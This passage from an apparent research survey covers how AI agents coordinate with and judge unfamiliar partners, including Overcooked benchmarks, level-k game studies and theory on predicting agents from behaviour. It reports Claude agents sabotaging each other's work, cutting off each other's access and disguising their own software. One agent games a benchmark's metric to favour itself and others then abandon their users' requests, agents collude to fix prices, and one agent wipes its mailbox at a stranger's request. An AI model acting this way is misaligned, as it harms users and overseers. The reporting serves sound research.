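Researchers often test these methods in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering dishes. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues argued that such tests can fail to distinguish coordination from exposure to unfamiliar states. Suppose a new partner leaves an onion on a counter where the agent's own copies never put one. The agent may get stuck because it has never seen an onion there, even though the two cooks' conventions don't conflict. When Gessler and colleagues added to the training states that an unknown partner might create, separately trained agents cooperated well in the original game. If their argument is right, much of the apparent progress in coordination could have come from agents seeing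 a wider range of states in training.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones looks similar. It lost because it misjudged an unusual position, and predicting the attacker's next move more accurately might not have prevented the loss.

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, a new version of the game in which seeing every state during training is not enough to coordinate with a new partner. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, starting positions are random, the recipe changes after each delivery, and the cooks lose points for wrong deliveries. Some tasks require the two cooks to work out a protocol while they play, and even strong zero-shot coordination methods struggle with these.

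### A test with held-out partners

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, used OvercookedV2 to test how well sequence models do in-context inference with new partners. They trained 80 partners by reinforcement learning, using FCP and three other methods meant to produce varied partners. They then trained a separate cook with each partner and recorded the cook's progress from random to skilled play. Filtering left about 150 million recorded steps.

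The two main methods for learning from these records are Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). AD trains a model to predict the learner's next action from its earlier episodes. Because the learner improves over those episodes, the model should learn how to improve. DPT learns to predict the best action from a sample of play, without having to imitate the learning process.

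For the test, the researchers replaced the trained partners with four families of hand-written ones. The least cooperative family does very little by itself, and the most capable can complete orders almost alone. A partner kept the same policy for all 100 episodes, so the agent had plenty of time to learn about it. One set of tests used six kitchens from training and another used two new ones. The average scores were as follows, with an agent that moved at random for comparison:

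| | AD | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Scores varied widely between partners, which the averages don't show. In four of the six familiar kitchens, AD and DPT scored 40 with the most capable family, about as much as the cooks in the training records had reached by the end. But the random agent scored between 35 and 40 with the same family, so the partner was responsible for nearly all of the score. With the two least capable families, AD and DPT scored zero in those kitchens. In another kitchen, a wide one, they scored −18 and −23 with the least capable family, while the random agent scored zero. They could also make a capable partner do worse. In one new kitchen, the most capable family scored about 18 with the random agent, 3 with AD and 2 with DPT.

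Jing and colleagues found almost no improvement from the first episodes to the last, although both methods are designed to improve during an interaction. Larger models performed modestly better, but their learning curves stayed flat. Letting the agents see their partners' actions helped in some cases and hurt in others, and a longer memory helped only in some settings. A method trained to maximise reward directly, instead of predicting actions, averaged 8.3 in the familiar kitchens and 3.4 in the new ones.

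Jing and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer their partners' policies. The flat curves support this, but the zeros could have another cause. An agent that trained mostly with competent partners may never have learned to fill an order with little help, and it would then score zero even if it understood its partner perfectly. This is again the problem of unfamiliar states, and it is hard to distinguish from a failure to infer policies when a test changes the partners' skill and conventions together.

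In-context inference can work in the easier case where new opponents come from the same family of policies as the training opponents. The learners in Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma identified such opponents within a game, with each opponent's policy defined by five numbers.

### Does more varied training close the gap?

The evidence so far suggests that training with varied partners narrows the performance gap between familiar and new partners when the new ones resemble those in training, but leaves a gap when they differ more. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) trained 630 simulated people for each task in *Assistax*, a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding and tooth brushing. These people differed in their disabilities and in how much force, speed and repeated contact they wanted from a robot. Robots that practised with some of them did worse with unseen people who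 had new combinations of preferences. The gap narrowed considerably when the training and test groups were alike.

Results with opponents are similar. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy trained in a single-player setting with policies from two methods that keep a growing population of opponents. The policies from the population methods were generally harder to exploit, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them, so none was close to an equilibrium.

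Methods that don't rely on variety can also make a policy robust, and the best method can depend on the game. *GARIP* (2026) kept a self-play agent close to a running average of its earlier policies. In a zero-sum version of a simple coin-collecting game, an exploiter averaged −11.3 against this agent and 7.8 against one held close to a fixed policy. In one board game, though, the plain self-play agent was the hardest to exploit, and it won 59 per cent of games against the running-average agent, which won 40 per cent.

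Tseng and colleagues suggest that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might still make it safe, since defending against each known attack takes little computing power. But in their arms race, training the attackers to find those attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Designers of cooperative agents face a similar problem if they have to imagine and train every kind of partner in advance.

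Tisnikar and colleagues have the agent estimate what its partner can do, which removes the need for a population of training partners. A person who leaves a heavy box for a robot to carry may have a plan or may be unable to lift it. After each task, the agent samples possible sets of abilities for its partner, simulates how the team would have acted with each, and keeps those that fit what happened. The partner's abilities carry over from one task to the next, whereas a policy learned in one kitchen may not help with another task. In simulations, the agent identified its partner's hidden abilities after a few tasks and assigned it fewer jobs it could not do.

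But the simulation assumes that the partner plans well. In 225 recorded games of Overcooked, the 15 human players often departed from the single best plan, and the agent could mistake an odd choice for an inability. Its estimates improved substantially once it compared each player with several plausible plans instead of one.

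## How do language-model agents judge other agents they do not know?

A language-model agent is a language model with tools for running commands, editing files and sending messages. KataGo and the Overcooked cooks each practised a single game with a limited range of partners. A language model has learned from text describing an enormous variety of people and programs, so few kinds of behaviour should be completely new to it. But when it meets an unfamiliar agent, it still has to work out which description fits.

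### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models behaved when their tasks conflicted. In each episode, three copies of one model had four hours to translate the same server software from Python, each into a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

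Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other and protect their own work by shutting down each other's programs, cutting off each other's access and disguising their own software. The attacks grew more aggressive over time.

The agents were right that something was interfering with their work, but they had little evidence of hostility. A saboteur and a colleague with conflicting instructions would both overwrite the files, just as Coop and Grim both cooperate with a cooperator. The agents could have told the two apart by asking the other agent what it was trying to do, but not by counter-attacking, because even a well-meaning agent may fight back.

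Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

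In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions. They left each other written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But in some Mythos 5 episodes that count as truces, one agent first won by force and then gave back what it had taken. Anthropic concludes that willingness to make peace doesn't simply rise with other abilities, and that a more capable model can also use force sooner. A commentary on the results, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, points out that Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 in truces, ahead of Mythos Preview.

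In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. It modelled its rivals well and won, but the other two agents then abandoned what their users had asked for.

### Whom to believe

Anthropic also tested whether a model could find out that a source was lying. The model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. The scouts reported on different but overlapping parts of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, so its reports eventually contradicted those of an honest scout. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable.

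Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85 accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy a listener could reach by identifying the liar. One objection, from the commentary on Anthropic's results, is that real agents may have dozens of sources, some of which may agree on a false story. Ignoring any source that two others contradict would then protect the liars.

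A second test required agents to trust information that only one of them had. In a "hidden profile" task, every member of a group knows some facts that favour the wrong option, while individual members hold other facts that together favour the right one. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know that the first candidate has an excellent degree, but only one knows that the same candidate was dismissed for fraud. The group will choose well only if that agent mentions the dismissal and the others give it enough weight.

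Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent. A coin toss would be right half the time, so discussion usually led these groups to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, which means that the models could weigh the evidence, but the low-scoring groups failed to pool it.

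Anthropic notes that making an agent more sceptical in general would help it with the lying scout but hurt it in the group. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so it must have been better at deciding when to trust, rather than just more or less trusting overall.

Agents also misjudge people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and control of their own machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. That person then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it offered to reset its whole email account. It asked the same person to confirm, then went ahead and lost access to its mail. Shapira and colleagues were looking for possible failures and did not measure how often they occur.

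### Copies of one model act alike

Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, where different people would often do different things. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started a software project at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

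In these experiments, this likeness mostly led the agents to interfere with each other, though an agent could in principle use it to predict its copies. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. In another test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each tried to get its own jobs accepted by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

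Acting alike can also help the agents at someone else's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Such sellers normally have a reason to undercut each other. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

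Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different companies' models. But an agent dealing with many copies of one model can't assume their mistakes will cancel out.

### What a model expects from a label

Sometimes an agent knows only what kind of thing another agent is. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) studies this case with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

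Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you", and each model played 50 times with each description. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents than against humans. The median guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, showed no such pattern. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's median guess was 50 against all three kinds of opponent.

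A guess of 20 is right if the others average 30. In an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, human players averaged about 37 in their first round, which makes the best guess about 25. The models therefore expected people to reason a little more deeply than Nagel's players did. Against AI models they guessed 0, as if every AI model reasoned perfectly. That guess is harder to defend, because Claude 3 Haiku's median guess was 33 against every kind of opponent. If half the players in a large group guess 33 and half guess 0, the average is 16.5 and the best guess is 11.

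Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, but a model that had only learned that computers are good at such puzzles could produce the same numbers. The words "like you" added little to the effect. They left the median guess unchanged for 13 of the 21 models, although the average fell slightly for nearly all of them.

### How many steps ahead models reason

The two-thirds game is so famous that a model may remember the answer instead of working it out. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses four games, built or altered so that published solutions don't apply and each level of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less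 gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player, who ignores the other, asks for 70. A level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and a level-10 player for 50.

The researchers tested four models against opponents whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning. In the other, the model had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. In these results, the past moves were regular enough to reveal the level.

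| Game | Model knows the level | Model sees past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Dividing a sum | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they could follow chains of reasoning much longer than the average of 1.5 steps that Camerer and colleagues found in people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in this condition because it tended to stop one step short, although it computed each best response correctly.

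Inferring the level from past moves was much harder in some games than in others. In the auction, the models were usually only one level off, and their answers were within one level of the correct one in 77.5 to 89.5 per cent of trials. In the game of dividing a sum, counting answers within one level as correct made almost no difference.

Models did better in trials where their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, was right in 21.4 per cent of those trials and 10.4 per cent of the rest. This is only a correlation, and it does not hold across models. Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way in 6 per cent of trials but was right slightly more often overall than the other three models.

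Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asks whether models change their level during a game. Groups of four copies of a model played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot, which paid each player 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token they contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

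People usually start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as they see others contributing little. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly on average. The largest model kept contributing in nearly every setting, even when it was told that the round was the last. Yet when Teo told this model how much the others contributed on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do.

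Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed way of playing for each kind of game and do not revise it. The evidence is limited, because copies that all contribute steadily give each other little reason to change. Teo also tested only Qwen 2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters, and notes that stronger models in another study did defect in the last round.

### Working with a partner

Agents that want the same thing may still fail to work together. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve small mazes alone and then with a copy of themselves. Each partner saw a map with about half the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The partners had to agree on each move and could communicate however they liked. The score was the share of the route completed.

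Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Combining two maps caused part of the difficulty, since about a third of the models also lost points when one agent received both halves. The rest came from having a partner. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in both systems, so neither copy noticed the mistake at first.

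Stronger models prevented such mistakes by explaining themselves at the start. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, describing what it could see and asking for what was missing. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini explained its map symbols but not its coordinates. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the results of two weak models that continued without it. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it could not have given them the solution.

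These models date from 2025, but Anthropic saw related problems with newer ones. It had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over twelve hours, and the games were bad in every case. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of often conflicting changes to the shared code and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

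Groups did well when agents did not depend on each other's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while separate agents with assigned areas found 21. But the group used about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas the separate agents had searched. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarizes the research as showing that models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly".

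### Forecasting a world without understanding its players

An agent may predict what will happen without knowing what the other agents are like. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The game's own programs controlled the civilisations, and each civilisation had hidden settings for traits such as aggression and interest in trade. Eleven language models read reports of a game in progress. They forecast quantities such as wealth and military strength, ranked the civilisations by trait, and inferred hidden rules of the world, such as how often disasters struck.

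In the table, 0 per cent is the score of a simple reference method, such as extending the current trend or guessing, and 100 per cent is an estimate of the best possible score.

| | Quantities | Traits | Hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53% | −2% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 55% | 39% | 56% |

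GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the best at forecasting quantities, but they ranked traits no better than chance. A civilisation's wealth next year depends heavily on its wealth now, so a model can forecast it without knowing whether the civilisation is aggressive. The models were also poor at predicting what would happen if the researchers changed something, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour. Most predicted the direction of the effect correctly more often than chance, but all eleven would have been more accurate about its size if they had predicted no effect.

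The failure with traits is partly due to limited evidence. Even an observer with privileged information scored only 0.59 on that task, and the researchers had to alter the game because several traits originally had little or no effect on behaviour. The last row of the table suggests that not knowing what to look for contributed to the failure with hidden rules. Sol's score more than tripled when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities.

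Knowing the players seems to help with decisions. Li and colleagues had four models advise an agent that was playing the game. Sol and Opus 5 improved its results the most, while Kimi K3 made them slightly worse, even though it was the best forecaster. The four models ranked in the same order on usefulness as on inferring traits and rules. Four advisers are too few to establish a link, but an example from Opus 5 shows how such knowledge can help. The agent had treated the possible loss of a city as certain. Opus 5 corrected this and advised spending the remaining gold on a single defender, which saved two cities.

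### Do models lack a picture of the other agent, or fail to use it?

A model that acts badly towards another agent may have no accurate representation of that agent, or it may have one but not use it when deciding what to do. Anthropic favours the second explanation. It concludes that all its models understand in general terms that sources have their own interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but are not disposed to act on this without a prompt. Scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because a bad move looks the same either way.

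Standard false-belief tests don't reliably show whether a model can reason about what others believe. In these tests, someone puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, another person moves it, and the model is asked where the first person will look. A correct answer shows little, because the story and its solution are all over the internet. A wrong answer can also mislead. In one variant, the container is a transparent bag, so the person can see what is inside, and models often overlook this. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many of these errors disappear when the question spells out what transparency implies, so the models were missing a fact about transparent bags rather than failing to reason about beliefs.

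Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring what a model expects its opponent to do independently of the model's own moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this in repeated games by decoding the model's expectations from the activity inside the network. The researchers then calculated the best response to those expectations. In about 95 per cent of games, that response would have earned more than the model's actual moves. For Llama 3.1 70B, responding to the decoded expectations would have captured 96.2 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Models also failed to act on the expectations they stated in words.

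Decoder results are the best evidence that models can represent an opponent and still fail to use that representation. However, a decoder may combine scattered pieces of information into a clear expectation that the model itself never forms. Zhang and Sarkar's study avoids this problem by comparing the models' moves with their written reasoning. When the correct request was 50, the models had identified the opponent almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, as a player who ignores the opponent would.

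In other experiments, the model's view of its opponent is itself wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also decoded this view. Against tit-for-tat, the model had the wrong view in almost half the rounds, but when its view was right, it learned to cooperate. Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the opponent only 26 per cent of the time but chose the best move 87 per cent of the time, because defecting is best there and the model tends to defect when unsure. Good play therefore doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent. Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game also suggests that models have faulty beliefs about their opponents, since GPT-5.4 chose far better once the researchers supplied the opponent's actual beliefs.

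Evidence is mixed on whether models only need a reminder to act on what they know about other agents. The opening message from o3 helped weak partners a lot, but it gave them a shared set of coordinates as well as a reminder. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), researchers told 16 models that handle images and text how many levels deep to reason about a partner. This did not reliably change their behaviour. Most models failed to give clear non-verbal signals, and their partners failed to act on the signals that did appear. However, the gap between knowing and acting may be narrowing in the newest models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) had agents create particular beliefs in simulated characters by controlling which rooms the characters visited and so what they saw. This was harder than answering questions about beliefs, but the results suggest that this may no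 longer be true for recent models.

Models therefore fail in both ways, depending on the task. They tend to misjudge the opponent when they have to infer its policy from a few ambiguous moves. When evidence is plentiful, they often have the information but don't act on it.

Anthropic's three-agent conflict looks more like a failure to act on what the model knew, at least for the newer models. While considering whether to lock the others out, one Mythos Preview agent noted that this could harm "real colleagues", so it had thought of an explanation other than hostility. Many agents also moved from sabotage to a truce within a single episode, with no change to their weights. This is less clear for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which often never settled. Anthropic compared models rather than prompts. Repeating the experiment with one added sentence, saying that other agents may have their own instructions,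 would show whether Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 needed only a reminder.

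## How much does past behaviour reveal about behaviour in a new situation?

The language models in these experiments usually had to judge another agent from a few moves or a short description. Even with a complete record of what the agent did in every situation it met and how things turned out, an observer would still have to guess how the agent will act when conditions change, just as it could not tell Coop from Grim before anyone defects. An observer who also knows what the agent wants, and that it is competent, should be able to do better. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much better. They find that the record does constrain what the agent might do, but often too weakly to rule out any action.

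### Causes, interventions and grounding

Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the agent's beliefs about it with structural causal models. Such a model consists of the relevant variables, a rule for working out each one from the others and from hidden factors, and the probabilities of the hidden factors. In a simple model of the weather, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, so the needle usually drops before a storm.

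An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rules governing the others unchanged. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down by hand breaks its link with air pressure, and this doesn't cause a storm. But a record of needle readings and storms would look the same if falling needles did cause storms. Two causal models can therefore fit all past observations equally well and still predict different results from an intervention.

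An agent is grounded if its beliefs about the results of its actions match what happens in its training environment. A grounded medical agent knows how often each treatment works for the patients it usually sees, but it may be wrong about why. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded, that it knows what has changed in the new situation, and that it picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model. Utility is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well things turned out. The observer has unlimited data on the results of every action, including the utility, but cannot see the agent's model.

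An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its actions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out an action, the observer has to find another action that the agent would prefer to it under every model that fits the agent's past behaviour. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the action ruled out is the dangerous one.

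### Two models that fit the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and a hidden factor divides patients into five equally common kinds. The agent must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each kind of patient under two possible models, first in training and then with the second drug.

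| Kind of patient | Level in training | Works in training | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| **Success rate of A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Success rate of B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models match the training results exactly, so a grounded agent could believe either one. They differ only about patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1. The agent will switch entirely to B if it believes model 1 and entirely to A if it believes model 2.

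In the example, model 1 is also how the world really works. An observer who knew this would know that B is the better treatment for patients on the drug, but could not be sure that the agent would choose it. The agent could have a false belief that led to no mistakes in training.

### Why it matters how common the new condition was

The observer can work out how large the uncertainty is. In training, 40 per cent of patients had level 1 without the drug. The drug changes nothing for them, so their results carry over. B worked for all of them (40 per cent of all patients), and A worked for half (20 per cent of all patients). For the other 60 per cent, the record does not rule out any result.

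In the worst case for B, it fails for all of that 60 per cent and A works for all of them. B then succeeds with 40 per cent of patients and A with 80 per cent, so the preference gap (the expected utility of B minus that of A) is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for A, it succeeds with 20 per cent of patients and B with all of them, so the gap in favour of A is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. An observer with no data could guarantee only −1. The record raises both lower bounds, but the observer still can't rule out either treatment, because that requires a bound above zero.

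The first theorem in the paper turns this reasoning into a general test. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out A if

P(level 1 and success, with B) > P(level 1 and success, with A) + P(level 0, with A)

All three probabilities come from the training record. The last is the share of cases in which the new condition did not hold, and the observer has to assume that A would have worked in all of them. The full theorem also covers agents that see other information, such as a patient's age, before they choose.

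If B always works at level 1 and A works half the time, the test succeeds only when more than two thirds of the training patients had level 1. Even if A never worked at level 1, that share would have to be more than half. An observer who wants to predict how an agent will behave under a rare condition will therefore usually fail this test, however long the record is.

Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the test fails, there are two models that fit the record but rank the actions in opposite ways, so no analysis of that record alone can show which ranking is correct.

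### What more knowledge buys

The observer can set tighter bounds on the agent's behaviour if the agent has also worked in other environments. Suppose a new hospital gives everyone both the blood pressure drug and a sleeping pill, and only 30 per cent of the original patients had level 1 and slept well. The share of unseen cases is then 70 per cent. If the agent has also treated patients in a trial where everyone took the blood pressure drug and 70 per cent slept well, that share falls to 30 per cent. With the success rates above, this is just enough to rule out A. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments in this way never makes the bounds looser.

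Vague information about the change is much worse than precise information. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure now works differently, the preference gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and no record of past behaviour can narrow that range. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is in the new population helps a little. In one version of the example, the agent moves to a group of older patients, 90 per cent of whom have level 1. For the level 1 patients, the guaranteed gaps are −0.55 in favour of B and −1 in favour of A. The formula for this case is cautious, so it may understate how predictable the agent is.

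Knowing something about causes improves predictions the most. Suppose no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whom the drug moves to level 1 would then respond like those who were already there, so B would work for everyone and A for half. The observer could then rule out A, which the same record didn't allow without this assumption. Bellot and colleagues show that a milder assumption also tightens the bounds: that no such hidden factor remains after accounting for a third, measured variable. In either case the agent has to share the assumption, because its choice depends on what it believes, and Bellot and colleagues suggest that someone could tell the agent about it.

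### Fairness and harm

People who deploy an agent may also want to know whether it believes its decisions are fair. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well had that person belonged to another group, for example the other sex. Suppose a decision turns out well for 70 per cent of one group. The record is consistent with the agent believing that it would have turned out well for none of these people, or for all of them, had they belonged to the other group. The agent could therefore believe that switching groups would change the proportion of good outcomes by anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

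This range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero. So an observer can never show from an agent's behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. No one in the record belonged to both groups, and data on other people cannot fill that gap without further assumptions.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a definition based on how the outcome would change if someone changed only the group and held everything else fixed. The record does limit what the agent can believe about this effect, but it never rules out a belief that the effect is zero.

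Harm is somewhat easier to infer. Under the definition used here, a decision harms a patient if the patient would have done better under a default decision. In the medical example, each treatment works for one third of the patients at level 0. If both work for the same third, an agent that gives B instead of the default, A, harms nobody. If they work for different thirds, it harms a third of these patients. Both cases produce the same success rates, so the observer can bound how much harm the agent believes it does but cannot find the exact amount.

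### Behaviour does not fix an agent's goals either

Bellot and colleagues' observer knows the agent's goal but is unsure of its beliefs. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behaviour, found a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner, since a planner could ignore the reward altogether.

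Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help an observer identify the person's goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols to that program, so explanations based on the person's real goal and on its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also uninformative, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

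A realistic explanation would probably be longer because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that the realistic explanation is longer.

People judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

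Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy, so it can predict every action without knowing what the person wants. The goal matters when the observer has to predict behaviour in a new environment from an incomplete record.

Inverse reinforcement learning programs avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three usual assumptions: the agent always takes the best action, takes better actions more often, or balances reward against keeping its behaviour random. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they prove that agents that always act optimally reveal less about their goals than agents that make random mistakes. For example, if an agent always picks its favourite of three options, its choices never show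 how it ranks the other two, whereas an agent that sometimes makes mistakes will pick the second-best option more often than the worst.

This advantage disappears when the environment changes. Suppose an action produces an apple or a pear with equal chance, and an agent acts as if the action were worth 5 points. It may value apples at 1,005 points and pears at −995, or the other way round, because both average 5. If the chance of an apple rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the action becomes worth 25 points to an agent that likes apples and −15 to one that likes pears, even though the two behaved identically before. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three planners, any change in how actions lead to results leaves the old behaviour compatible with goals that are as different as possible in the new environment. The same happens if the agent starts to weigh future rewards slightly differently.

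These are worst cases, and an observer who had good reason to exclude such extreme values could infer more. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in the record of behaviour can lead an observer to infer completely wrong goals. This is also a worst case, because their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and they expect such agents to be rare.

Uncertainty about goals adds to uncertainty about beliefs. In one version of the medical example, the agent defines recovery in its own way. The observer knows only that when the official measure shows success, the agent agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The guaranteed gaps then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, both gaps fall to −1 and the record is useless.

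### Agents that are not exact optimisers

Real agents don't know the exact probabilities of results and don't always choose the best action. A theorem about perfect agents is still relevant to them, because most departures from perfection make prediction harder. If the agent's probability for any event in training may be wrong by up to 0.1, the guaranteed gaps in the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent notices only large differences between actions, the observer can rule out an action only when another beats it by a wide margin. The bounds also assume unlimited data, which real observers don't have.

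Agents that act from habit are an exception. If such an agent gave B most often in training, it will keep giving B, which makes it easy to predict, because it never uses a model of what the new drug does. Teo's results suggest that some language models may be like this. But an agent that will reconsider when conditions change can have the same training record, so an observer needs some reason beyond past behaviour to believe that an agent is acting from habit.

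### Looking beyond one record

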